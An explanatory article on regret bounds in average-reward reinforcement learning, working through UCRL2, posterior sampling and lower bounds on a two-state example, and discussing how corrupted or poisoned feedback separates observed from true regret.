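# Regret minimisation in average-reward reinforcement learning, and what corrupted feedback does to it

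## The problem: an agent that never restarts and is judged by average reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents that learn by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number called the reward, arrives in a new situation, and adjusts its later choices to collect more reward. Much of the field works with tasks that end and start afresh, such as games. Average-reward reinforcement learning deals with tasks that go on indefinitely, such as managing a warehouse's stock, and scores the agent by its long-run average reward per step. The central theoretical results bound the agent's regret, which is the reward it forgoes because it has to learn the best behaviour instead of knowing it from the start. Researchers have proved for several algorithms that regret grows more slowly than time, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

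These proofs assume that the agent observes the true rewards and state transitions. But sensors fail, and people with an interest in the agent's behaviour can tamper with the signals it learns from. A learner can then meet its guarantee on the feedback it receives and still perform badly in the real environment.

### States, policies and gain

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has S states and A actions, a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability P(s'|s,a) of moving to each next state s'. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 by convention. A policy assigns an action to each state.

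An MDP with two states, x and y, and two actions illustrates most of the ideas. From either state, the action "toward x" leads to x with probability 0.9 and to y with probability 0.1, while "toward y" leads to y with probability 0.9 and to x with probability 0.1. The reward is 1 for any action taken in x and 0 for any action taken in y.

The gain of a policy is its long-run average reward per step:

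ρ(π) = lim (1/T) · E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] as T grows.

In the example, the gain is the share of time the agent spends in x. An agent that always plays "toward x" lands in x nine times out of ten, so its gain is 0.9. Under one of the two mixed policies, the agent tries to stay put at every step, and under the other it tries to switch states. In both cases it is as likely to leave x when in x as to leave y when in y, so it spends half its time in each state and its gain is 0.5.

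| Policy | Action in x | Action in y | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always toward x | toward x | toward x | 0.9 |
| Stay put | toward x | toward y | 0.5 |
| Switch | toward y | toward x | 0.5 |
| Always toward y | toward y | toward y | 0.1 |

The optimal gain, ρ*, is therefore 0.9. No policy that changes over time would beat it, because in a fixed MDP some stationary policy maximises the average reward.

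### Bias, and the Bellman equation solved

The gain does not reflect where the agent starts, which is fine for an infinite run, but a learner also needs to know how much better one state is than another. The bias h(s) measures this as the extra total reward from starting in s, compared with earning the gain at every step. Under the policy "always toward x", an agent that starts in x collects 1 on the first step and 0.9 on average at every later step. This is 0.1 more in total than earning the gain at every step, so h(x) = 0.1. An agent that starts in y collects 0 on the first step and then 0.9 on average, so h(y) = −0.9. The difference between the two biases is 1.

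The optimal gain and bias satisfy the average-reward Bellman equation, one line for each state:

ρ + h(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + Σ P(s'|s,a) h(s') ].

The left side is an average step's reward plus the worth of the current state. The right side is the reward now plus the expected worth of the next state, under the best action. In the example both actions have the same effect from either state, so the same maximum appears in both lines:

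ρ + h(x) = 1 + m

ρ + h(y) = 0 + m

m = max{ 0.9h(x) + 0.1h(y), 0.1h(x) + 0.9h(y) }

Subtracting one line from the other gives h(x) − h(y) = 1, whichever action attains the maximum. The "toward x" entry of m exceeds the "toward y" entry by 0.8 · (h(x) − h(y)) = 0.8, so "toward x" is the best action in both states. Setting h(y) = 0 gives h(x) = 1 and m = 0.9, so ρ = 0.9 by the second line. The first line also holds, since 0.9 + 1 = 1 + 0.9.

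We could set h(y) = 0 because adding the same constant to both biases leaves the equation true. Subtracting 0.9 from each bias in the pair (1, 0), for example, gives (0.1, −0.9), the pair from the direct calculation. Because the equation doesn't determine this constant, Talebi and Maillard (2018), in *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Reinforcement Learning in MDPs*, call it a bad habit to define the bias by this equation. The constant doesn't affect the span, which is the largest bias minus the smallest and equals 1 here.

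The bias also measures how much reward a wrong action loses. "Toward y" gives the same immediate reward as "toward x", but it lowers the chance that the next state is x from 0.9 to 0.1. Since the bias of x is 1 higher than that of y, each use of "toward y" loses 0.8 in expectation.

### Why continuing tasks drop the discount

Most reinforcement learning methods multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, for some discount factor γ below 1. This is partly for convenience, since discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite over an endless task, where it could otherwise grow without limit.

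Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, argue that discounting changes the task. They use an MDP with a single real choice between two loops, where going left gives a reward of 1 at once and going right gives 2 after five steps. Left has the higher discounted value when the discount factor γ is small, and right does when γ is large enough. If both loops take equally long and the delayed reward counts as 2γ⁵, the switch comes at γ ≈ 0.87, but going right gives twice the average reward whatever γ is. For any given MDP there is a critical discount factor above which the discounted optimum also maximises average reward. That critical value depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which a learner doesn't know in advance, and most algorithms that learn discounted values become less stable as γ approaches 1.

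The claim in their title is stronger and concerns agents whose state space is too big for a table. With a table, one policy is best from every state at once, but with an approximation, each of two available policies may be better from some states and worse from others, so "best" is undefined until someone decides how to weight the states. The regret bounds for finite MDPs concern tables, so they don't depend on this stronger claim. The argument that matters for them is that the critical discount factor is unknown. The claim also doesn't rule out using γ inside an algorithm. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, plan with a discount factor of 1 − 1/T, where T is the number of steps, and still prove a bound on average-reward regret.

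In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) regard average reward as the more suitable objective for tasks that run in cycles or have no final state, such as inventory management and scheduling. They also point out that this objective lacks the contraction property of the discounted one. Applying the discounted Bellman update to two different guesses of the state values shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its previous size, so repeating the update leads to the same answer from any starting guess. At γ = 1 this guarantee no longer holds. Starting from zero in both states, the undiscounted update in the two-state example produces the pairs (1, 0), (1.9, 0.9), (2.8, 1.8) and so on. Both values keep growing by 0.9 per round, which is the gain, while their difference stays at 1, which is the span.

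In this example the answer is still easy to read off. In an MDP that cycles with a fixed period, the differences can oscillate forever. *REGAL* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2012) gives every action some chance of leaving the state unchanged, because its convergence argument requires this.

A continuing task also has no restart. In an episodic task, the environment returns to its start after a fixed number of steps, so a bad action can spoil at most one episode. Without restarts, the learner has a single stream of experience and must recover from each mistake on its own, if recovery is possible.

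### Ways back, and environments without one

Researchers classify MDPs by how easily an agent can move between states. In an ergodic MDP, every policy eventually reaches every state. The two-state example is ergodic because every action has at least a 10% chance of leading to each state. In a communicating MDP, some policy leads from any state to any other, though a bad policy may get stuck. A weakly communicating MDP may also contain states that every policy eventually leaves for good; the remaining states communicate. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses "weakly communicating" for what most other works call communicating, which matters when comparing the conditions of two theorems.

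*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010), which introduced the learner UCRL2, uses the diameter D to measure how hard it is to move between states. D is the largest expected number of steps needed to get from any state to any other, using the fastest policy for each trip. An MDP is communicating exactly when D is finite. In the example, the fastest way from y to x is to keep playing "toward x", which succeeds with probability 0.9 per step and so takes 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 steps on average. The trip from x to y takes equally long, so D ≈ 1.11. Jaksch and colleagues motivate D by noting that a suboptimal action taken while exploring may carry the learner into a bad part of the MDP, from which it may need up to D steps to return.

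When rewards lie in [0,1], the span is never larger than the diameter. Bartlett and Tewari prove this by noting that an agent in a poor state can move to a good one and behave optimally from there, losing at most ρ* per step on the way. The difference in bias between the two states is therefore at most ρ* times the expected number of steps. In the two-state example this bound holds with equality, since 0.9 × 1.11 = 1.

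The span can also be far smaller than the diameter. Bartlett and Tewari describe an MDP in which the agent can never leave state 2, which gives a reward of 1 per step. State 1 gives 1 − α and has an action that moves to state 2 with probability ε. The span is α/ε, which is only 0.1 when α = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, yet D is infinite because nothing leads back to state 1. The infinite diameter is harmless here because state 2 is the better state. (Strictly, the example falls just outside their definition of weakly communicating, because the other action in state 1 can keep the agent there forever. Giving that action a smaller chance than ε of moving to state 2 fixes this without changing the span.)

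An irreversible action can do lasting harm when the learner doesn't know where it leads. In an example like one from *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026), the start state gives a reward of 0, and the learner moves from it to one of two permanent states. Action 1 leads to the good state, which gives a reward of 1 at every step, and action 2 leads to the bad state, which gives 0. If a second possible environment swaps the two actions, a learner that doesn't know which environment it is in can't tell which action is the good one. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025).

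The learner can't tell the two environments apart before its first action, so it plays action 1 with the same probability p in both. The optimal gain is 1, so over T steps the learner loses only the first step's reward if it chooses correctly, and T if it doesn't. Its expected loss is p + (1 − p)T in the original environment and (1 − p) + pT in the swapped one. These losses add up to T + 1 for every p, so at least one of them is (T + 1)/2 or more. Later data can't reduce the loss, because only the first action affects it.

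This is why proofs of sublinear regret start with a condition on the environment. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) states that the optimal gain must be the same from every state, because otherwise a learner can unknowingly enter a region where it is lower and lose a fixed amount per step from then on. Weak communication is a condition on the transitions alone, and it guarantees equal optimal gain whatever the rewards are. *A Model-free Learning Algorithm for Infinite-horizon Average-reward MDPs with Near-optimal Regret* (2020) describes weak communication as required for low regret. This is a little too strong for an individual MDP, since suitable rewards can also equalise the optimal gain in one that is not weakly communicating.

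Zamir and colleagues also treat a weaker measure, γ-regret, which compares the learner with the best it could do from the states it actually visits. Sublinear bounds on γ-regret need no condition on the transitions. But in the Heaven or Hell problem, a learner that picks the bad state has a total γ-regret of γ, which is less than 1, because nothing better is available to it after the first step. Plaut and colleagues object to this whole family of measures because an agent that has entered Hell counts as a success. The same defect appears in the two-state example, which has no trap. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters, and in each state both actions give the same reward, so "always toward y" has zero γ-regret with a gain of 0.1.

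Their own solution is a mentor whom the agent can ask what to do in unfamiliar situations. Under assumptions about how knowledge carries over between similar states, they prove that both the regret relative to the mentor and the number of questions grow more slowly than T. Without such a mentor, the first thing to check when choosing a learner is whether the real system contains an action that nobody can undo. If it does, a guarantee for communicating MDPs doesn't apply.

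### Regret

For MDPs where the optimal gain doesn't depend on the start, regret after T steps is

Regret(T) = T·ρ* − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T).

The benchmark T·ρ* is slightly artificial, since even an agent that knows the environment completely doesn't earn exactly that. In the two-state example, the optimal policy has an expected regret of −0.1 if it starts in x and 0.9 if it starts in y. Jaksch and colleagues show that in general the best achievable expected reward differs from T·ρ* by an amount of order D, which doesn't grow with T.

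Up to a similar constant, expected regret is the number of wrong actions times their price, as Talebi and Maillard show for the general case. In the example:

expected regret = 0.8 × (expected number of "toward y" actions), give or take at most 1.

An agent that plays "toward y" on a random tenth of its steps forever, for example to keep exploring, has a regret of about 800 after 10,000 steps and 8,000 after 100,000. Its regret is linear in T, and its average reward stays at 0.82. Another agent explores less and less, playing "toward y" only about √T times by step T. Its regret is about 80 after 10,000 steps and 800 after a million, or 0.0008 per step, so it is sublinear in T. Sublinear regret means that the average reward converges to the optimal gain.

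A no-regret learner has sublinear expected regret in every environment of a stated class, so whether a learner qualifies depends on the class. "Always toward x" has almost no regret in the example, but it is not a no-regret learner if the class also includes the MDP where y gives reward and x doesn't, because its regret there would not be sublinear.

### Observed regret and true regret

Regret is calculated from rewards and an optimal gain, both of which depend on the environment. When feedback is corrupted, regret can be calculated in either of two environments, which Rakhsha and colleagues denote as separate MDPs, one for the original environment and one for the poisoned environment that the learner faces. Observed regret is calculated in the environment implied by the corrupted feedback, and true regret is calculated in the uncorrupted one. If a learner receives corrupted feedback, a no-regret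 proof can at best bound its observed regret.

Suppose that in the two-state example the reward signal is reversed, so that the agent observes 0 in x and 1 in y, while its movements between the states are unaffected. The environment it observes is an ordinary ergodic MDP in which "toward y" is the best action and the optimal gain is 0.9. A good learner will therefore choose "toward y" almost every time. If it plays "toward x" 100 times and "toward y" 9,900 times over 10,000 steps, its observed regret is only about 0.8 × 100 = 80, but its true regret is about 0.8 × 9,900 = 7,920. Choosing actions by coin toss would have given a true regret of about 4,000, so the learner does worse here than an agent that acts at random.

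Researchers on simpler problems have long had to choose between the two measures. *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (2020) measures regret on the genuine losses, which the learner incurs, although it observes only the corrupted ones. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) likewise measures regret on the clean rewards. For MDPs, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) distinguishes a state's true reward from its observed reward, and proves sublinear regret for an agent that can work out the true reward.

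*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2024) defines both regrets for bandits, which are MDPs with a single state. If an adversary can manipulate at most C rewards, the two regrets differ by at most 2C, because the manipulation can change the benchmark's total and the learner's total by up to C each. When C is small, it hardly matters which regret a theorem bounds. When C grows in proportion to T, as with the reversed signal, a bound on observed regret no longer implies sublinear true regret.

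Which of the two regrets matters depends on whether the corruption changes the reward itself or only the record of it. If customers pay less because someone interferes, the lower reward is real and the learner is right to respond to it. If only the record of the payment is false, the system's owner bears the true regret, and the problem may not be visible in the learner's data.

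## How an optimistic learner works, step by step

A learner that always plays the policy with the best results so far can get stuck. In the two-state example, if its first few tries of "toward x" happen to end in y, it rates the action poorly, stops using it, and never collects the data that would correct the mistake. Optimistic learners avoid this by giving each action the highest value consistent with the data so far. An action with little data gets a high value, so the learner tries it, and the new data either confirm the value or bring it down.

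UCRL2, which Jaksch and colleagues first presented in 2008, applies this principle to whole MDPs. It divides its single stream of experience into episodes, which are stretches of time during which the learner keeps to one policy. The MDP does not restart when an episode ends.

### The procedure

In the pseudocode below, a hat marks an estimate from the data and a tilde marks a candidate value. The user supplies the error probability δ.

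```
t = 1
repeat (one pass = one episode):
    t0 = t
    for every state s and action a:
        N(s,a)    = number of visits to (s,a) so far
        r̂(s,a)    = average reward recorded at those visits
        p̂(s'|s,a) = share of those visits followed by state s'
        d_r(s,a)  = √( 7 log(2·S·A·t0/δ) / (2 max{1, N(s,a)}) )
        d_p(s,a)  = √( 14·S·log(2·A·t0/δ) / max{1, N(s,a)} )
    confidence set = all MDPs with rewards in [0,1] where, for every (s,a),
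        |r̃(s,a) − r̂(s,a)| ≤ d_r(s,a)
        ‖p̃(·|s,a) − p̂(·|s,a)‖₁ ≤ d_p(s,a)
    π = policy with the highest gain in any MDP of the set
        (found by extended value iteration)
    play π, recording rewards and next states, until the visits to
        some pair (s, π(s)) in this episode equal max{1, N(s, π(s))}
```

The first condition on the confidence set gives each reward an interval around its average. The second puts the next-state probabilities in an "L1 ball", the set of distributions within some L1 distance of the estimate. The L1 distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, so (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3) are 0.4 apart, and no two distributions are more than 2 apart. Both widths shrink with the square root of the number of visits, so a learner needs four times the data to halve them.

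The constants are conservative. In the two-state example with δ = 0.1, a state-action pair with 74 or fewer visits by step 1,000 has a transition width of at least 2, so the learner still treats every transition distribution as possible.

Extended value iteration searches the whole confidence set at once. The set contains infinitely many MDPs, but Jaksch and colleagues merge them into a single one, in which the learner chooses an action together with any reward and any transition probabilities that the set allows for it. The procedure starts from u(s) = 0 in every state and repeats the update

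u_new(s) = max over a of [ r̃(s,a) + max over p̃ of Σ p̃(s'|s,a) u(s') ],

where r̃(s,a) is the highest reward in the interval. The inner maximum looks hard but has a simple solution. The procedure adds d_p/2 to the probability of the state with the highest u and takes the same amount away from the states with the lowest u. It can move only half the width because the L1 distance counts both the addition and the removal.

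Unlike the ordinary undiscounted update, the extended version can't oscillate forever. The transitions it chooses always include some chance of reaching the highest-valued state, even from that state itself, which breaks any fixed cycle. The iteration stops when the increases in the states' values over a round differ by less than 1/√t0. The resulting policy's gain is then within 1/√t0 of the highest in the set.

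The last line of the pseudocode is the doubling rule, which ends an episode when the learner has used some state-action pair as often within the episode as in all earlier episodes. Policies that rely on a barely tested action therefore run for less time than those that rely on well-tested actions. *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Tarbouriech, Garcelon and colleagues, 2019) shows why this matters when the agent must reach a goal state. Some policies never reach the goal, and UCRL2 does not test for this, but such a policy keeps visiting the same pairs until their counts double and the rule interrupts it. A later variant, UCRL-V, from *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019), uses different confidence sets and an extended form of the doubling rule.

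### One round of the two-state example

Suppose the learner has taken 100,000 steps in the two-state example with δ = 0.1 and is about to start a new episode. It has mostly played "toward x" and has tried "toward y" only 150 times in x and 500 times in y. Suppose also that its estimates equal the true values. The formulas above then give the following table.

| State and action | Visits | Estimated chance of x next | Highest plausible chance of x next | Highest plausible reward | Optimistic value |
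|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, toward x | 89,850 | 0.9 | 0.934 | 1 | 1.816 |
| x, toward y | 150 | 0.1 | 0.942 | 1 | 1.823 |
| y, toward x | 9,500 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.077 | 0.950 |
| y, toward y | 500 | 0.1 | 0.561 | 0.334 | 0.824 |

The optimistic value in the last column is the highest plausible reward plus 0.873 times the highest plausible chance that the next state is x. The factor 0.873 is the span of the optimistic bias. If the optimistic bias is 0 in y and h in x, the span is h, and the better action in each state gives ρ̃ + h = 1 + 0.942h and ρ̃ = 0.077 + h, where ρ̃ is the optimistic gain. Solving these equations gives h = 0.873 and ρ̃ = 0.950.

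In state x, the learner chooses the rarely tried action. Its estimated chance of leading to x is only 0.1, but after 150 visits its transition width is still 1.68, and adding half of that raises the chance to 0.942. The well-tested action's chance rises by only 0.034. In state y, the action "toward y" also gets a large bonus, but after 500 visits the bonus isn't large enough for the learner to choose it.

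So after a long and successful run of "toward x", the learner switches to playing "toward y" in x and "toward x" in y. This "switch" policy has a true gain of 0.5 per step, but the learner's estimate is 0.950. The learner spends half its time in x, so it takes about 300 steps to visit the pair (x, toward y) another 150 times, and then the doubling rule ends the episode. The episode adds about 150 × 0.8 = 120 to the regret.

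After 300 visits, with the estimate still at 0.1, the highest plausible chance of x after "toward y" falls to 0.696. The learner returns to "toward x" in both states and stays with it for roughly 96,500 steps, until the visits to (y, toward x) have doubled. The width for "toward y" in x can grow again only as the logarithm of t0 increases. If the estimate doesn't change, the learner will not try that action in x again until about step 20 billion.

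### Why the regret grows more slowly than time

Jaksch and colleagues use this pattern to prove a guarantee. The outline below breaks their proof into six steps, each with a note on whether it needs genuine feedback. In it, r and p are the true mean rewards and transition probabilities, and ρ̃ and h̃ are the optimistic gain and bias.

1. The true MDP lies in the confidence set, with high probability. Two standard inequalities limit how far an average of independent draws can stray from its true value: Hoeffding's for the rewards and one by Weissman and colleagues for the transitions. The chance that the set misses the true MDP at step t is less than δ/(15t⁶), and with high probability such failures add at most √T to the regret. (Needs genuine feedback: the draws must come from the true r and p.)

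2. The optimistic gain is at least ρ*, apart from the 1/√t0 that the early stop of the iteration can cost. The learner picks the highest gain in the set, and the true MDP is one of the candidates. The regret of an episode is therefore at most the sum of ρ̃ − r(s,a) over its steps, plus a small correction. (Needs genuine feedback, through step 1.)

3. The Bellman equation of the optimistic MDP splits each ρ̃ − r(s,a) into three parts: r̃ − r, then Σ (p̃ − p)h̃, then Σ p·h̃ − h̃(s). The first is at most 2d_r. For the second, p̃ and p both lie within d_p of p̂, so they are at most 2d_p apart. At worst, then, p̃ shifts a probability of d_p from the state with the lowest bias to the one with the highest, and the loss is at most d_p times the span of h̃. (Needs genuine feedback: r and p must lie within the stated widths.)

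4. The span of h̃ is at most D, the diameter of the true MDP. The merged MDP contains the true actions, so its own diameter is no larger than D, and the span never exceeds the diameter. (Needs genuine feedback. *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (2019) singles out this bound as the key observation in such proofs, and states its condition: the true MDP must be in the set.)

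5. The third part from step 3 is the expected bias of the next state minus the bias of the current one. Over an episode these terms cancel, apart from at most D at the ends and chance fluctuations that add up to order D√T. Fluctuations of the rewards around their means add another term of order √T. (Needs genuine feedback: the recorded next states must be draws from p, and the recorded rewards must be draws with mean r.)

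6. The widths sum to order √T. A pair's width is proportional to 1/√N, and 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n is less than 2√n. The learner updates its widths only between episodes, but the doubling rule keeps the widths in use from becoming too outdated, so the constant rises only from 2 to √2 + 1. Over all pairs the sum is at most (√2 + 1)√(SAT). (Holds for any feedback, since it only counts visits.)

The episode above illustrates steps 3 and 6. The learner expected a reward of 0.950 per step but earned 0.5. The inflated transition estimate for "toward y" in x accounts for 0.37 of the 0.45 shortfall, and the inflated transition and reward estimates for "toward x" in y account for 0.04 each. The learner can lose much only where its confidence widths are large, and playing the policy shrinks them.

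Step 6 is also why corrupted feedback is dangerous for such a learner. The confidence intervals narrow as observations accumulate, whether or not the observations are accurate. With the reversed reward signal, the intervals become just as narrow as before, but around false values, and all six steps still hold for the MDP the learner observes.

If the tamperer adapts to the learner, the proof fails earlier, at step 1, because no fixed MDP generates the data. Jaksch and colleagues cite a result by Yu, Mannor and Shimkin (2009) for rewards that change at every step. It shows that an opponent who chooses the rewards in response to the learner's history can inflict a loss linear in T.

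The S inside the transition width comes from Weissman and colleagues' inequality. An L1 ball has to cover errors in all of the roughly 2^S combinations of next states. In *Concentration Inequalities for Multinoulli Random Variables*, Qian, Fruit and colleagues (2020) examined whether a better inequality could remove this dependence on S. They found that when all S next states are equally likely, the typical L1 error after many observations grows as √S, so the radius of an L1 ball that contains the true distribution with reasonable confidence must grow too.

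### Posterior sampling

A learner can also draw a plausible MDP at random instead of searching for the most favourable one. This method is called posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling. The learner keeps a probability distribution over the transition probabilities of each state-action pair and updates it after every visit. This is usually a Dirichlet distribution, in which each parameter is the number of observed moves to one next state, plus 1. In the plain version, the learner draws one complete MDP from these distributions at the start of each episode, solves it and plays the resulting policy.

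This makes a large difference in the two-state example. "Toward y" in x has led to x on 15 of 150 visits, so its posterior has a mean of 0.105 and a standard deviation of 0.025. A draw above 0.9 is practically impossible. Plain posterior sampling would therefore keep choosing "toward x" where UCRL2 spends 300 steps on "toward y".

But step 2 of the proof no longer holds automatically, because a randomly drawn MDP may have a lower gain than the true one. For tasks with fixed-length episodes, *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (2016), by Osband and Van Roy, bounds the Bayesian regret, which is the expected regret averaged over a prior distribution of environments. This average can be low even if the learner does badly in a few environments, so someone running the learner in one particular environment may want a worst-case guarantee.

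Agrawal and Jia (2017), in *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning*, had to make the method more optimistic to prove a worst-case guarantee for average reward. They keep UCRL2's doubling rule, but widen the posterior by dividing its counts by a constant, and draw many samples for each state-action pair. Each sample becomes a separate action in a merged MDP, as in UCRL2. The learner plays the best policy of that MDP, which any standard method can find because the number of actions is finite. A single sample for a pair is optimistic enough with a probability of only about 1/S, but with on the order of S samples, up to logarithmic factors, at least one very probably is. This restores step 2, up to a small error, and the rest of the proof proceeds as for UCRL2.

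The 2017 version claimed a regret bound smaller than UCRL2's by a factor of √S. Qian and colleagues' calculation contradicts its lemma that the L1 error doesn't depend on the number of states. The journal version, *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Agrawal and Jia, 2022), restores the factor, so its bound is of the same order as UCRL2's. The later bound is the one to use when comparing learners.

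Unlike plain posterior sampling, the algorithm with the proven guarantee in the journal version doesn't use the posterior for pairs with few visits. Instead, it lowers each estimated probability by a margin and adds the total removed to the probability of one randomly chosen next state. In the two-state example with a planned run of a million steps, the published constants set the threshold for "few" at about 2.5 million visits to a single pair, so the learner never uses the posterior. On the counts in the table, the substitute rule can raise the chance of x after "toward y" to 1, and the learner would then try the action, as UCRL2 does. Agrawal and Jia didn't try to optimise the constants and expect that much smaller ones would suffice. Until someone proves that, the worst-case guarantee covers only the modified algorithm, not plain posterior sampling with its low exploration.

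Posterior sampling also needs genuine feedback. Its posterior comes from the same counts as UCRL2's estimates, and it narrows with every recorded move, whether the record is true or false. Agrawal and Jia assume for simplicity that the learner knows the rewards, so only false reports of the next state could mislead it. They say that standard techniques extend the method to unknown rewards, which would expose it to false rewards as well.

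### What an observer sees

UCRL2 mostly follows one policy for long runs of steps. It starts at most SA·log₂(8T/SA) episodes up to step T, which in the two-state example is 83 episodes in the first million steps and 123 in the first billion. In many new episodes, the learner recalculates its policy and arrives at the same one.

When the policy does change, it changes abruptly and often without visible cause. The trigger is a count that has doubled, and the results may have been excellent until then, as in the example. A sudden switch to a clearly worse policy is therefore normal and doesn't show that anyone has tampered with the feedback. UCRL2 makes no random choices, so an auditor can instead use its record of rewards and states, its settings and its tie-breaking rule to recompute which policy it should be playing. With posterior sampling, the auditor also needs the random numbers the learner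 used. This check can detect a faulty learner but not false entries in the record.

These detours become rarer with time, and the average reward settles. Jaksch and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the number of steps in episodes whose average regret exceeds any fixed level grows only with the logarithm of T. *Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2013) notes that the UCRL2 analysis confines the average reward to a band around ρ*, so an average that is too high would also be suspicious. In practice, the proven band is too wide to be useful for detecting suspicious averages. For the two-state example with an error probability of 0.1, it extends 0.43 either side of 0.9 after a million steps, and still 0.05 after a hundred million.

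In some environments, UCRL2 never settles on a policy because its list of states includes one that it can't reach. It has no data on that state, so it must allow that the state gives the maximum reward forever, and it can never rule out a tiny chance of getting there. Tarbouriech and colleagues describe a small example with two possible policies. The action with fewer visits has the wider confidence ball, so it seems to offer the better chance of reaching the unreachable state. UCRL2 plays that action until its count has grown and the other action looks better, and it alternates between the two forever. In this example, knowing the rewards in advance removes the problem, because UCRL2 then no longer overestimates the unreachable state's reward.

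Jaksch and colleagues acknowledge this failure and sketch a repair. It has the learner treat every transition it has never observed as impossible and test rarely visited state-action pairs between episodes. The regret bound then keeps its order but gains a large constant.

Some of this persistent exploration is unavoidable. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) considers a family of environments in which one action has either a small chance of leading to a better state or no chance at all. The optimal gain is 1 if the better state is reachable and 1/2 if it isn't. A learner that gives up after some number of failed tries will be wrong in environments where the chance is too small to detect in that many tries. The paper proves that without prior knowledge, no efficient learner can keep its regret logarithmic when the state is unreachable.

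The list of states is therefore worth checking when setting up such a learner. In a warehouse model, including a stock level higher than the shelves can hold is enough to keep UCRL2 switching between policies indefinitely.

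## Choosing an algorithm and reading its guarantee

UCRL2's proof ends in an explicit formula. Jaksch and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its regret after T steps in any communicating MDP is at most

34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ)).

Later researchers have worked on the factors that multiply √T. Their algorithms also differ in what the user must know beforehand and how much computation they need. The table omits constants and logarithms and follows a comparison by Zamir and colleagues, whose own algorithm, FOCUS, fills the last two rows.

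| Algorithm | Leading regret term | Must know the span? | Tractable? | Burn-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | D·S·√(AT) | no | yes | never optimal |
| REGAL | span·S·√(AT) | yes | no | never optimal |
| SCAL | span·S·√(AT) | yes | yes | never optimal |
| KL-UCRL | √(S·T·ΣV) + D·√T | no | yes | never optimal |
| EBF | √(span·SAT) | yes | no | span⁶S⁴A⁴ + span⁶S⁶A² + span³S¹²A³ |
| PMEVI-DT | √(span·SAT) | no | yes | span¹⁰S⁴⁰A²⁰ |
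| FOCUS, span known | √(Var·SA) | yes | yes | span·S³A |
| FOCUS, span unknown | √((span + 1)·SAT) | no | yes | span²·S³A |

A later subsection explains V and Var, which measure randomness. An algorithm is tractable if the number of operations it needs grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. The burn-in is the number of steps after which the bound is of order √(span·SAT), and "never optimal" means that the bound keeps a larger factor no matter how long the algorithm runs.

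Fruit and colleagues introduced SCAL in 2018, Zhang and Ji introduced EBF in 2019, and Boone and Zhang introduced PMEVI-DT in 2024. KL-UCRL, from 2010, replaces UCRL2's L1 ball with a region based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. Talebi and Maillard point out that an L1 ball allows the optimistic MDP to assign probability zero to a next state the learner has already seen, which the new region prevents. The KL-UCRL bound in the table is theirs and holds for ergodic MDPs.

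### The lower bound and its hard instance

Jaksch and colleagues also prove that no learner can guarantee regret below the order of √(DSAT). Their proof uses an instance in which one slightly better action is hidden among many ordinary ones. *Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) rebuilds this instance with an explicit value for every part.

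Their MDP consists of S/2 blocks, each with a bad state that gives a reward of 0 and a good state that gives 1. In the good state, every action returns the agent to the bad state with probability q. In the bad state, all but three actions reach the good state with probability q. The other three move the agent between blocks, which form a binary tree. An agent that stays in an ordinary block spends half its time in the good state, so its gain is 1/2. In just one block, one action reaches the good state with probability q + η, which raises the gain by about η/(4q).

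The order of the bound follows from a short calculation:

1. In n tries, the better action has about nη more successes than an ordinary one, while chance alone moves the count by about √(nq). The learner therefore needs about q/η² tries to tell them apart.
2. There are almost SA/2 candidates, and the learner can test them only in bad states, about half the time. The search takes on the order of SA·q/η² steps.
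3. Until the search succeeds, the learner loses about η/(4q) per step.
4. A large η makes the action easy to find and a small η makes it cheap to miss. The worst choice makes the search last for the whole run, so η = √(q·SA/T), and the total loss is about ¼·√(SAT/q).
5. Getting from a bad state to a good one takes 1/q steps, and so does getting back. The paths through the tree are short by comparison, so D is about 2/q and the loss is of order √(DSAT).

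The rigorous version by Jaksch and colleagues has a coefficient of 0.015 and requires at least 10 states and 10 actions, so it doesn't cover the two-state example. Shihab and colleagues raise the coefficient to 0.0200 for moderately large problems, and to 0.0291 for problems with at least 100 states and 100 actions, provided the diameter and run length are large enough.

The proven lower and upper bounds on regret are still very far apart. With 10 states, 10 actions, a diameter of 20 and a million steps, the lower bound is 0.015 · √(2·10⁹) ≈ 670. This bound concerns expected regret, whereas UCRL2's upper bound holds with high probability. Setting the failure probability δ to 1/T makes the two comparable, because a failure adds at most T to the regret and therefore at most 1 to its expected value. The upper bound is then about 113 million, which is more than the million units of reward at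 stake. Shihab and colleagues warn against dividing the coefficient of one bound by that of another unless both bounds have the same form, the same logarithms and the same prior information. On their own hard MDPs, a heuristic optimistic learner had an average regret of between 31,882 and 81,157, and the lower bound was never more than 2.2% of the observed regret. This experiment can't show whether the learner or the lower bound has more room to improve.

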